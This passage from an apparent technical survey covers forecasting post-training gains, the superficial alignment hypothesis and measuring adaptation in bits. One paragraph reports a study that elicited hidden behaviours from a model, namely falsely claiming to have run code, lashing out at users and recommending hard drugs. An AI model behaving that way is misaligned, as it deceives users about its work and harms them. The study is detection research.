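General model quality could produce much of this correlation. Larger and newer models tend to be better at judging responses and, after post-training, at writing them. If general quality correlated at 0.95 with each of the two scores, the scores would correlate with each other at about 0.90 (0.95 × 0.95) even if nothing else connected them. The instruction-tuned versions also came from different companies using different recipes, and a company that is good at pretraining is probably good at post-training too. A better test would compare base models of similar size and quality after identical training.

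Li and colleagues found that multiple-choice knowledge tests such as MMLU correlated only weakly with performance on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations. They also ran the same reinforcement learning on three base models for 200 steps, using HealthBench. Qwen2.5-14B finished first, followed by Qwen3-4B and Qwen2.5-7B, which was the order their RuDE scores predicted. The scores correctly placed Qwen3-4B above the larger Qwen2.5-7B, but Qwen3-4B belongs to a newer generation that may be better in general. A random guess would also put three models in the right order one time in six.

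Small models may also struggle with the test itself. On the pairs with the most flaws, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 41.4% over the four subjects. Guessing would give 50%, so an inability to tell the responses apart can't fully explain the score. The prompts are very long, and some small models may fail to answer in the required form.

### Final scores and gains

Most of these studies predict a model's final performance, which partly depends on how good it was before training. Predicting how much it will improve is harder. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* measured both final accuracy and improvement on individual mathematics problems, using 18 post-training runs on two small models, one of which had already been distilled from a stronger model. The runs on each model largely agreed about which problems improved, so most of the variation in average gain between problems was predictable in principle. For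 problems the starting models rarely solved, the best predictors measured before training captured only 30% and 24% of the predictable variation in gain for the two models, compared with 54% and 58% for final accuracy.

The difference between predicting the final success rate and predicting the gain was clearest on problems that the distilled model already solved more than half the time. On these problems, its success rate before training had a rank correlation of 0.90 with its success rate afterwards but −0.79 with the gain, because a problem it already solves 95% of the time has little room to improve. A measurement can therefore predict the final success rate well without identifying where training would help.

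The gains of another post-trained version of the same model predicted the gains of a new run better than all the advance measurements combined. Their average correlation with the new run's gains was 0.52 for one model and 0.34 for the other, while the combined measurements reached 0.33 and 0.17. This only helps if both versions came from the same starting model, since gains on the two starting models had a correlation of only 0.25.

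*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* found a similar difference between whole models. A 4-billion-parameter base model scored higher on competition mathematics than a 1-billion-parameter one, both before and after reinforcement learning, but it didn't gain more from the training. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematics-heavy text to the smaller model's pretraining increased the gain. Someone deciding whether reinforcement learning is worth paying for would look at the gain rather than the final score, which matters more for choosing a model to deploy.

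### A worked forecast

Suppose a developer has two SFT checkpoints from the same base model and can run GRPO on only one. Checkpoint A comes from two epochs of training and checkpoint B from eight. The developer draws 64 samples from each on 100 problems and counts the correct ones. All the numbers here are invented.

| Correct samples out of 64 | Problems, checkpoint A | Problems, checkpoint B |
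|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | 30 |
| 48 | 20 | 0 |
| 16 | 40 | 0 |
| 8 | 0 | 20 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 |
| 0 | 20 | 30 |

Checkpoint A has 1,640 correct samples out of 6,400, a pass@1 of 0.26. Checkpoint B has 2,000, a pass@1 of 0.31. Because each problem has exactly 64 samples, pass@64 is the share of problems with at least one success. The developer can also estimate the share of groups of eight samples that would contain both right and wrong answers. For a problem with 16 successes in 64, that share is 1 − 0.75⁸ − 0.25⁸, or 90%. For one with 60 successes it is only 40%, because most groups would be entirely correct.

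| Measure | Checkpoint A | Checkpoint B | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 0.26 | 0.31 | B |
| Pass@64 | 0.80 | 0.70 | A |
| Groups of eight with mixed results | 58% | 30% | A |
| Held-out loss | 0.62 | 0.71 | A |
| Entropy | 0.23 nats | 0.12 nats | A |
| Good response chosen, out of 1,000 pairs | 640 | 650 | Neither |

Four measures favour A, but they aren't independent. Pass@64 and the share of mixed groups come from the same samples, and the extra SFT probably explains both B's higher loss and its lower entropy. The gap in pass@64 is also uncertain. With 100 problems, its standard error is about 6 points if the two checkpoints' results are independent, though using the same problems for both would normally reduce it. The difference in response discrimination is well within sampling error.

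The developer should still choose A for a long GRPO run. B's advantage comes from 30 problems that it already solves nearly every time, so training on them can add little. A has 60 problems that it solves between a quarter and three quarters of the time, and most groups on those problems would give a training signal. B might stay ahead in a very short run because it starts 5 points higher.

Predicting A's final score is much harder. The developer needs to know how pass@64 relates to pass@1 after training under this particular recipe, and Kang and colleagues suggest finding out by running reinforcement learning on a few checkpoints and fitting a line. Suppose earlier runs gave

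final pass@1 = 0.12 + 0.5 × pass@64

The forecasts would then be 0.52 for A and 0.47 for B. With half as many training steps, the line might instead be 0.18 + 0.3 × pass@64, giving 0.42 and 0.39. Both forecasts are lower, but A is still ahead. Any rule that forecasts a higher final score for a higher pass@64 would give the same ranking, so the developer can rank the checkpoints without knowing the line. In Kang and colleagues' Mistral results, pass@64 also predicted the ranking better than the scores themselves, with a rank correlation of 0.92 but an R² of only 0.57.

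Ranking is still difficult when the candidates are close. If each forecast has an independent error with a standard deviation of 3 points, a candidate predicted to lead by 5 points has about an 88% chance of finishing ahead. With a predicted lead of 1 point, the chance is about 59%.

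## Small-data fine-tuning and the superficial alignment hypothesis

Some models have changed a great deal after training on a thousand examples, and a few after only one. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis as an explanation. It holds that a model's knowledge and capabilities are "learnt almost entirely during pretraining", while alignment teaches the model "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". If so, they reasoned, a rather small set of examples should be enough to tune a pretrained model.

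People use the name "superficial alignment hypothesis" for three different claims: that post-training adds little new knowledge, that it needs little data, and that it changes only style. Any of these can be true without the others. Training on a few sentences can teach a model who won last week's election, which takes little data but adds knowledge. A model that learns to check its arithmetic gains no new facts but gets more answers right, so more than its style has changed. A developer may need a large dataset to make a model follow a simple format every time, even though this changes only its style.

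*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) argues that critics have exploited these undefined terms and that supporters rely on seemingly unrelated kinds of evidence. Some cite small datasets, some cite updates that change few of the model's weights, and others cite prompts that work without training. The paper's own definition uses the length of the program needed to adapt a model to a task.

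### LIMA's thousand examples

Zhou and colleagues made LIMA by fine-tuning LLaMA 65B, a base model from Meta, on 1,000 prompts and responses, or about 750,000 tokens. They took 750 of these examples from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit fiction forum, wrote 200 themselves, and adapted 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. Crowd workers compared LIMA's answers to 300 new prompts with those of other systems, and rated LIMA's answer as equal or better 43% of the time against GPT-4, 58% against Google's Bard, and 65% against DaVinci003, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback. LIMA also did better than a copy of the same base model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples.

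None of LIMA's 1,000 training examples was a conversation with several turns. In ten test conversations, LIMA failed on 15 of 42 turns. After Zhou and colleagues added 30 conversations to the training set, it failed on 1 of 46, and the share of excellent responses rose from 45% to 76%. They concluded that the model had learned to converse during pretraining and needed only a little further training to use that ability.

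This is good evidence that a strong base model needs little data to become a pleasant chat assistant. It is much weaker evidence about knowledge, because people comparing two answers may prefer the clearer one without checking the facts. Zhou and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on up to 16 times as many examples, but ChatGPT's ratings of its responses did not improve. However, all the extra examples came from Stack Exchange, and a helpfulness rating on a six-point scale could easily fail to reflect an improvement in mathematics or programming.

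### Where a tuned model departs from its base model

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, looked for more direct evidence by comparing models token by token. They had Llama-2-7b-chat answer 1,000 prompts, always choosing its most probable token. At each position they gave the base model the same preceding text and recorded how highly it ranked the token the tuned model had chosen. The base model ranked that token first at 77.7% of positions and in its top three at 92.2%. The results were similar for two other pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, including one from the Mistral family.

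The tokens that the base model ranked lower mostly expressed style or caution, such as "Thank", "However" and "cannot", and they were more common near the start of a response. In one example, when the base model was given the opening of the tuned model's response, it ranked the key word of the answer, "Chihuahua", first.

These ranks can make the two models look closer than they are, because the base model receives the tuned model's text at every step. In a 200-token answer, 7.8% of positions is about 16 tokens. If the base model gave each of those tokens a probability of 0.02, it would produce all 16 only about 7 times in 10²⁸ attempts, even with every other token supplied. Other wordings might work as well, so this is not the probability of a good answer. But a high average rank doesn't mean the base model would often write such an answer on its own.

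Lin and colleagues therefore also tested whether a prompt alone could produce good answers. Their method, URIAL, puts a general description of a helpful assistant and three example answers, about 1,000 tokens in total, before each question. GPT-4 and ChatGPT scored the responses from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness, factuality and safety. The table shows the average scores.

| Base model | Simple template | URIAL prompt | Developer's tuned version |
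|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Llama-2-70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |
| Mistral-7B | – | 4.63 | 4.44 |

For Llama-2-7B, the URIAL prompt closed about 91% of the gap to the tuned version. For the other two models, it did better than the developers' own tuning. Tuning can also make answers worse. When asked whether Facebook had changed its name, Mistral-7B answered correctly with the URIAL prompt, but the tuned version said the name had not changed. Lin and colleagues caution, however, that tuning may still be necessary for mathematics, coding and agents that act over many steps.

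A small number of changed tokens can matter most in mathematics. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, compared Qwen3-4B-Base with a copy trained by GRPO. They let the base model write each solution but substituted the trained model's top token wherever the two models' top choices differed, which was about 4% of positions. On 120 AIME problems, pass@1 was 10.0% for the base model, 19.3% for the trained model and 18.4% for the mixture, which recovered about 90% of the gain. The same procedure recovered 87% of the gain for a Llama-3.2-3B model on MATH-500, so the finding is not specific to Qwen.

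Four per cent of a typical solution is still about 250 tokens, and most of them were not markers of style. Zhang and colleagues examined successful solutions to 19 problems that the base model had failed 16 times. About three-quarters of the substitutions were ordinary changes of wording, while openings and pause words such as "Wait" made up under 3%. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", as the trained model did, recovered 35% of the gain, but forcing it to write "Wait" at fixed kinds of places cut pass@1 to 4.5%. The trained model therefore differed from its base at few positions, but the effects of those differences were far from superficial.

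### One model's pretraining with another's fine-tuning

If knowledge comes from pretraining and behaviour from fine-tuning, it should be possible to take them from different models. Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, do this with a large base model and two small models, one before and one after fine-tuning. For each possible next token, they compute

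p(token) ∝ p(large base) · p(small tuned) / p(small base)

The ratio shows what fine-tuning changed in the small model. Suppose someone asks where a musician was born, and the models assign probabilities to a year, the right city and a wrong city. The probabilities below are invented.

| Next token | Large base | Small base | Small tuned | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
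| Right city | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.88 |
| Wrong city | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.10 |

The small tuned model has learned to answer with a place but can't identify the right city. The large base model has learned which city is right, but on its own it would probably answer with a year. Together they usually give the right answer.

Mitchell and colleagues combined base models of one size with the fine-tuning of models of another size, within the Llama-1, Llama-2 and Falcon families. They tested the combinations on everyday requests and questions about science and history. A large base model with a small model's fine-tuning achieved nearly 70% of the improvement in factual accuracy that a large tuned model showed over a small tuned one. Applying a large model's fine-tuning to a small base model mainly improved helpfulness.

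In three model families, this supports the claim that post-training adds little factual knowledge. The helpfulness result fits less well with the claim that only style changes. If fine-tuning taught every model the same simple style, fine-tuning a larger model shouldn't have helped much more. GPT-4 judged both qualities, and in a check on 100 responses it agreed with human annotators only 61% of the time about whether a response contained a factual error. When the researchers examined 30 of the disagreements, they usually agreed with GPT-4.

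### Competition mathematics from a few hundred solutions

In early 2025, two papers extended the hypothesis from chat to reasoning, both by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang et al., 2025) collected about 59,000 questions with reasoning written by a Gemini model, and chose 1,000 for quality, difficulty and variety. *LIMO* (Ye, Huang et al., 2025) selected 817 problems from tens of millions of candidates and paired them with carefully chosen solutions. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

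| Study | Starting model | Fine-tuning examples | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | none | 26.7 | 84.0 |
| s1 | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 1,000 | 50.0 | 93.0 |
| s1 | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 59,000 | 53.3 | 92.8 |
| LIMO | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | none | 16.5 | 79.4 |
| LIMO | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 817 | 57.1 | 94.8 |
| LIMO | Qwen1.5-32B-Chat | 817 | 10.0 | 60.4 |

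The two groups' AIME scores for the same starting model differ by 10 points before any fine-tuning. AIME has only 30 problems, and Ye and colleagues averaged over 16 samples per problem, while Muennighoff and colleagues normally took the single most likely answer. The small test also makes it hard to tell whether adding the other 58,000 examples to s1's training data helped. The 95% interval for their effect on AIME runs from a loss of 13 points to a gain of 20.

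Both groups started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which is not a true base model because it had already been instruction-tuned. Its pretraining also included a great deal of mathematics and code. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that this pretraining contained so much reasoning that their examples only activated an existing ability. Ye and colleagues tested the role of pretraining by fine-tuning Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, which has the same architecture and size but had weaker pretraining in mathematics and code, on the same 817 examples. It finished 47 points lower on AIME. Some of that gap probably existed before fine-tuning, so it doesn't measure how much less Qwen1.5 gained.

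Both sets of experiments tuned Qwen models, so they give no evidence that a few hundred examples would work as well for another family. The choice of examples also matters. Training on a random 1,000 examples from s1's pool gave 36.7% on AIME, and training on 1,000 chosen only for variety gave 26.7%, no better than the starting model. A small number of examples can still contain a lot of text. With a limit of 16,384 tokens per example, LIMO's training set could contain up to about 13 million tokens, compared with LIMA's 750,000.

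### Reinforcement learning on a single problem

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, reduced the training set to one problem. The table compares the average score on six mathematics tests after training on one problem with the average after training on 1,209.

| Starting model | Before | One problem | 1,209 problems |
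|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 17.6 | 35.7 | 35.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 22.4 | 40.2 | 42.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 17.5 | 19.0 | 19.8 |

In all three models, training on one problem produced most of the gain from training on the full set. The gains were large only in the Qwen models, which had undergone extra pretraining on mathematics. Llama improved little with either training set. Llama models can improve more, though. When Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on a much larger problem set, its MATH-500 score rose from 46% to 59%.

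One of the most effective problems asks for the wind speed that produces a given pressure on a sail. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B could usually carry out every step except the final cube root. Of 128 samples, 58% gave 12.7, which is correct to one decimal place, but only 6% gave 12.8, the answer in the key. At that rate, about 41% of GRPO's groups of eight samples would have contained a rewarded answer from the start.

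The model's accuracy on this problem approached 100% within 100 steps, but its scores on other problems kept improving long afterwards. Each step used 1,024 samples, so the 1,860 steps that gave the best MATH-500 score used about 1.9 million, more than the 1.64 million in the 48,000-problem training run discussed earlier. A tiny dataset therefore doesn't mean the model needed little training.

Much of the improvement may have come from learning to finish an answer properly. Before training, the model repeated the word "Highlight" on one test problem and never gave an answer. When Wang and colleagues removed the reward and kept only a term that encourages varied outputs, the score on MATH-500 still rose from 36.0% to 63.4%. With the reward included, training on the wind problem raised the score to 74.8%. These are the best scores from each run, so they somewhat overstate performance, but they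 suggest that about 70% of the gain did not require rewarding correct answers. Wang and colleagues also attribute much of the gain from the 1,209-problem set to better formatting.

*One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that training on one carefully selected mathematics problem also improved performance in physics, chemistry and biology. An artificial problem combining several subjects worked better than any natural one. The gains are therefore less likely to come only from practice at one kind of mathematics, but they could still come from better formatting, which could help in every subject.

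### Objections and replies

Raghavendra and colleagues challenged the claim that fine-tuning needs little data. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024), they found that performance keeps rising with more examples. In the Interconnects newsletter post *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, Lambert cites their paper as clear evidence that post-training can teach new skills. But Lambert also points out that most of the gain usually comes early, even with a mathematics dataset of 14.3 million examples. It is also hard to know whether a skill is entirely new, since the pretraining data may have included examples of it.

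Suppose a model's score rises from 20% to 50% after fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, and to 65% after 100,000. A supporter of the hypothesis can cite the first 30 points, and a critic can cite the last 15. The continued rise is evidence against the claim that a small dataset is enough. It is much weaker evidence about where the ability came from, because more training can make an existing skill more reliable.

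Lambert accepts that post-training mostly extracts and amplifies useful behaviour already in the base model, a view he calls elicitation, but rejects the word "superficial". The Allen Institute raised the average score of its OLMoE Instruct model from 35 to 48 by improving post-training while leaving most of pretraining unchanged. Reinforcement learning on mathematics can also teach a base model to write long chains of reasoning, which then improve its scores on many other tests. This is a strong objection to the claim that post-training changes only style, but it is compatible with the claim that most knowledge comes from pretraining. Part of the disagreement is about where pretraining ends, because Lambert counts the high-quality text that developers add near the end of pretraining as post-training.

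*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) suggests that how much of alignment is superficial depends on the task. It isolates the superficial part of what a tuned model has learned and adds only that part to the base model. The resulting model was safer and less toxic than the base model, but it fell short of the fully tuned model on school mathematics and on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods.

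Sun and Dredze (2024), in *Amuro & Char*, raise a more direct problem for forecasting, because they found that fine-tuning helped most on tasks where the model had shown no ability beforehand. They fine-tuned checkpoints from throughout the pretraining of OLMo-1B and measured performance before and after, with four worked examples in each prompt. On some tasks, the checkpoints improved early in pretraining and then levelled off. On others, including judging whether one sentence follows from another and summarising a news story, they never improved during pretraining, and these were the tasks where fine-tuning helped most.

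A supporter can reply that a flat score doesn't prove the ability was missing. The model may be able to interpret two sentences without having learned which label to give them, and fine-tuning could quickly teach it the labels. Sun and Dredze also found that further pretraining sometimes improved a model in ways that appeared only after fine-tuning, which suggests that pretraining was adding something the earlier test couldn't detect. A model also has less room to improve on tasks it already does well.

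This reply defends the hypothesis but makes it harder to test. If 800 examples are enough, supporters can conclude that the knowledge was already there, and if they aren't, as with Qwen1.5, that pretraining hadn't supplied enough of it. Both explanations may be right, but the hypothesis can predict the outcome only if someone can measure that knowledge before fine-tuning.

### Signs that an ability is close at hand

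A developer who finds that 1,000 examples are enough to bring out an ability learns that the base model was already close to having it, but only by doing the training. To predict this beforehand, the developer needs evidence from the base model's outputs.

A developer can measure how highly the base model ranks each token in the planned fine-tuning examples. Lin and colleagues used a tuned model's answers, which don't exist before fine-tuning, but good answers from people or another model can replace them. If the base model ranks nearly every token highly and the exceptions are greetings, headings and connecting words, a small dataset will probably be enough. If the exceptions are key facts or the choice of the next step in a proof, the model may lack knowledge or skill that a few examples can't supply. Any fluent text contains many tokens that are easy to predict, so the developer should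 also measure ranks on flawed answers for comparison.

Zhang and colleagues' results show that ranks have limits. The base model's confidence helped identify the positions where reinforcement learning would change its predictions most, but not which token the model should choose there. Where the two models disagreed, using the base model's top choice instead of the trained model's lost most of the benefit beyond the opening word. A forecaster may therefore be able to find the important decisions without knowing whether training will teach the model to make them well.

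Prompting gives evidence about whole answers. If a few well-written examples in the prompt greatly improve the base model's responses, as they did for Llama-2, fine-tuning on similar examples should work too. Trying several openings is also easy, and in Zhang and colleagues' experiment a single word recovered about a third of the gain. For mathematics, counting unfinished answers, as described earlier, would have shown in advance that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B could gain a lot from better formatting.

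All these signs are more informative when they are positive than when they are negative. Muennighoff and colleagues found that taking the most common answer among up to 64 samples from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct still performed worse than the model fine-tuned on 1,000 examples. Zhang and colleagues found that the power sampling described earlier recovered only 18% to 27% of the gain from reinforcement learning on MATH-500 and gave no consistent improvement on AIME. A forecaster relying on either method would have underestimated the gains from training. These checks also don't cover the dispositions that a small, narrow dataset can change as a side effect.

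LIMO's two starting models, Qwen1.5 and Qwen2.5, could be used to test whether token ranks forecast the results of small-data fine-tuning. A researcher could compute how highly each model ranks the tokens in the same 817 solutions, and how much those ranks improve when the prompt includes solutions to other problems. If token ranks are predictive, Qwen2.5 should have a clear advantage, especially at the steps where a solution could go wrong. Two models could show only whether the idea is plausible, and a reliable forecast would need the same comparison across many base models from different families.

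## How much information adaptation takes

The amounts that a thousand training examples, a short prompt and ten million changed weights add to a model are hard to compare. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues convert all three to bits, using the length of the shortest program that gets a given score from a given model.

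### The shortest program that does the task

A task consists of inputs, such as school mathematics problems, and a rule for scoring answers. A program's score is its average over the inputs. Task complexity is the length of the shortest program P that scores at least δ on task T:

C(T_δ) = min { length(P) : score(P) ≥ δ }

A program that solved 90% of school mathematics problems from scratch would need to handle English as well as arithmetic, so it would presumably be very long. Conditional task complexity lets the program use a model's weights θ without counting them towards its length:

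C(T_δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score(P, using θ) ≥ δ }

The difference is the information the model holds about the task at that score:

I(T_δ; θ) = C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ)

If the shortest program for a task took 10 billion bits without the pretrained model and 5,000 bits with it, the model would hold all but 5,000 of those bits. In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis is that many useful tasks have high complexity on their own and low complexity given a pretrained model. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found no principled cut-off for "low", so they plot the score against program length. Reaching 70% can take very little information and reaching 80% far more, so scores that keep rising with more data don't refute this version of the hypothesis.

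No algorithm can compute task complexity in general. The length of any working program is an upper bound on the length of the shortest one, but a shorter program may exist. Without a model, even a reasonable upper bound is hard to find, so nobody has measured I(T_δ; θ) directly.

### Building a program from a prompt, data or weights

The simplest kind of program stores a prompt and puts it before every question. Another kind stores training examples, fine-tunes the model on them when it runs, and then answers the questions. A third kind stores the result of fine-tuning as an adapter, a small set of numbers that modifies the model's weights. The usual method is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves each weight matrix fixed and adds the product of two much thinner matrices. The researchers count the Python script and everything it loads except the model and standard software libraries.

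The program compresses stored text with the model, so the text takes little space. Arithmetic coding gives a text of probability p a code of about log₂(1/p) bits. A 100-token solution in which every token has probability 0.5 takes 100 bits, compared with about 3,200 as plain text. When the program stores training data, it compresses each batch using the model as trained on the earlier batches, and decompresses it by repeating the same training steps. A prompt's compressed length is its negative log-probability under the base model, so a forecaster can compute it without training the model.

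### Results for three tasks

Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested pretrained checkpoints of SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters) and Olmo3 (7 and 32 billion). Without adaptation, the models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits (545 bytes) raised Olmo3-32B's score to 72.2%. A program about 275 times as long, at about 1.2 million bits (151 kilobytes), raised it to 78.4%, about six points higher. Much longer programs did not improve substantially on that.

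A program of 3,992 bits raised Olmo3-7B's English-to-French translation score from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation. The scripts alone take about 2,000 to 8,400 bits, so ordinary code makes up about half or more of these very short programs. Instruction following took more information. The models reached their best scores on IFEval, which checks rules such as "use only lowercase", with programs of slightly over 10 million bits (1.25 megabytes).

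Prompts generally gave the best results at the shortest lengths, stored data at medium lengths, and adapters at the longest.

The researchers also compared checkpoints from different stages of training. With random weights, Olmo3-7B scored at most 1.1% on GSM8K and 26.6% on IFEval, where meaningless text can satisfy some instructions, such as avoiding commas. With pretrained weights, the best scores were 67.6% and 68.5%, and reaching them took about 5 million bits for GSM8K and 25 million for IFEval. After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits barely improved the scores, so post-training had removed most of the need for further information. However, both models' post-training had included training data for these two tests.

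For SmolLM3, post-training raised the best GSM8K score from 58.4% to 82.8%. The pretrained checkpoint needed at most 50 billion bits, about 6.2 gigabytes, to reach its best score, but this bound is probably very loose. It is about the size of all the model's weights, whereas the compressed fine-tuning data takes only about 30 million bits, so a program that stored the data and repeated the training exactly would be over a thousand times shorter.

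### Training a handful of parameters

Another way to limit information is to train only a few parameters. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2025) trained random subsets of a model's parameters. Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to half of the gap between the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one, and recovering 95% took thousands to tens of thousands. Across several model families and kinds of task, recovery followed a logistic curve as the number of trained parameters grew, rising slowly, then quickly, then levelling off.

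Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went smaller with a method called TinyLoRA. It changes each weight matrix W to

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ

Here U, Σ and V come from W, and the P matrices are random and fixed. Training adjusts only the numbers v₁ to vᵤ, which many weight matrices can share. Thirteen such numbers at 16 bits each take 26 bytes.

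The table gives average scores on six mathematics tests after GRPO on difficult problems. The last column is for training every weight.

| Model | Untrained | 13 or 16 parameters | About 200 | About 400 to 500 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 32.7 | 37.1 | 45.0 | 46.1 | 48.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 40.3 | 50.1 | 53.2 | 54.4 | 55.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37.2 | – | 43.7 | 52.8 | 59.5 |

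For the second model, 196 parameters seem to recover 87% of the gain from full training. But Morris and colleagues took the first and last columns from another group's study of reinforcement learning on base models, while their own runs on this model started from the instruction-tuned version. If the starting points differ, some of the apparent gain existed before training. The GSM8K baseline is also inconsistent, at 76% in the paper's text and 88.2% in its results table, so 13 parameters added either about 15 points or fewer than 4. The comparison for Qwen2.5-Math-7B is more trustworthy because it is a base model. On that model, 196 parameters recovered 29% of the gain and 392 recovered 70%.

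The comparison between training methods is more convincing, because Morris and colleagues ran both themselves. On GSM8K, the 7-billion-parameter model reached 91% after GRPO training of 13 parameters and 95% with 120, but only 83% and 84% after SFT. They suggest that SFT has to fit every token of the example solutions, including wording that doesn't affect the answer. A right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit per sample, or at most 90,000 bits over their whole GSM8K run, all of it about whether the answer was correct.

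All these experiments were on mathematics. Llama models needed about ten times as many parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance, and the researchers note that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems. They also suggest that the updates may mainly teach a style, such as writing longer solutions.

Larger models generally needed fewer parameters. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) found a similar pattern with data. Fine-tuning on 29 reasoning examples from DeepSeek-R1 recovered substantial reasoning performance in the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Instruct, but gave small or negative gains in the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter versions. A research summary from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, describes a minimal LoRA adapter that recovered 73% to 90% of the 32-billion-parameter model's fully fine-tuned performance on reasoning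 tests. Such an adapter has about ten million parameters, or 0.03% as many as the model. At 16 bits each, they take up 20 megabytes, over 100 times the size of the 151-kilobyte program.

### How many bits the training data supplied

The size of an adapter shows how much information it could hold, but not how much it learned. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, estimate the second quantity from the training losses. They add up the loss on each example just before the model trains on it, then subtract what the same number of new examples would cost the final model:

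EDL = Σ lossᵢ − n · (final test loss)

Suppose it takes 1,400 bits in total to encode 1,000 training answers, each as the model first encounters it, and the final model needs 1 bit per new answer. The excess description length is 1,400 − 1,000 = 400 bits, which is the amount of generally useful information that training extracted. If the answers were random, the model might memorise them, but the excess would stay near zero because memorising them would not help with new ones.

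*Bits That Count* (2026) reports that when a model already has an ability, a few bits from a single example can often unlock much of the model's best performance. Teaching a new ability to a comparable level took orders of magnitude more bits. Measuring this could help a developer tell whether training is unlocking an existing ability or teaching a new one, but the measurement requires a training run and can't be done from the base model's samples alone.

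Limiting the number of trainable parameters can also distinguish between behaviours that look equally absent from a model's outputs. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a post-trained model, on examples of three behaviours it did not show on their test prompts: falsely claiming to have run code, lashing out at users, and recommending hard drugs. An earlier large search had found prompts that produced the false claims, but none that produced the other two behaviours. Training 5% of an adapter's parameters produced 64% as much false claiming as training all of them, and none of the other two behaviours. The model learned nothing when too few parameters were trained, and the differences between behaviours disappeared when all were trained. The method needs examples of the behaviour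 in advance, and its error rates are unknown.

### Rare answers and short programs

Suppose a base model answers a prompt correctly with probability p. Two people with the same model and random seed can generate identical numbered lists of samples, so one can identify a correct answer for the other by sending the number of the first correct sample. That number is usually around 1/p, which takes about log₂(1/p) bits to send. If p is 1 in 10,000, that is about 13 bits.

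Those 13 bits only identify an answer to one prompt, so identifying answers to 1,000 such prompts would take about 13,000 bits. But if one method that the model rarely uses solves them all, an instruction to use it might take 200 bits and work on every such prompt, including ones nobody has tried yet. The length of the program therefore depends on both how rare the successes are and what they have in common.

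Teaching a model 1,000 unrelated ten-digit phone numbers, by contrast, takes a long program but changes the answers to only 1,000 questions. Each number takes about 33 bits, so the program needs at least 33,000 bits, over seven times the length of the one that brought Olmo3-32B to 72.2% on GSM8K.

Levin's coding theorem of 1974 makes a similar connection for computer programs in general. *Characterizing Learning in Deep Neural Networks using Tractable Algorithmic Complexity Analysis* (2026) explains that an output that randomly chosen programs produce often must have a short program. But the theorem doesn't let a forecaster calculate the length of a program for the whole task from a base model's success rate on one problem. A forecaster would need to sample many problems and look for a shared method among the rare successes.

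### Small programs with large effects

A short program can change every answer a model gives. Suppose a base model replies to English questions in French once in a million samples, and adaptation makes it do so every time. The KL divergence, which measures how far the output distribution moves, is about 20 bits on each prompt. The program length, which measures how much someone has to specify to produce the change, might be only about 20 or 30 bits in total, because the instruction "Answer in French" is enough to change nearly every word of every answer.

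The same applies to changes in the weights. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, added random noise to all of a model's weights, tested thousands of noisy copies on training problems, and let the 50 best copies vote on each answer. Each copy can be recreated from the random seed that generated its noise, so specifying the 50 copies means naming 50 seeds out of 3,000, which takes about 360 bits. With Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, this method reached 86.7% on GSM8K. Putting answers the model already had into the required format contributed 19.0 points of that score, and solving problems it had previously got wrong contributed 12.3. Copies that did better on one task often did worse on others, so a change that takes this few bits to specify can also do damage that a test of the target task would miss.

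### The cost of finding a short program

Specifying the 50 seeds takes 360 bits, but finding them requires testing 3,000 copies of the model. If one random change in 20 helps, a helpful one takes about 4 bits to specify and about 20 trials to find, compared with 30 bits and about a billion trials if one in a billion helps. Gan and Isola found that helpful changes become more common as models grow. The method failed on a 100-million-parameter GPT-2 and scored close to zero on models with no pretraining.

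More generally, the cost of a blind search doubles with every extra bit. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) expresses the cost of finding a program with a language model's guidance as

2ᶜ · τ

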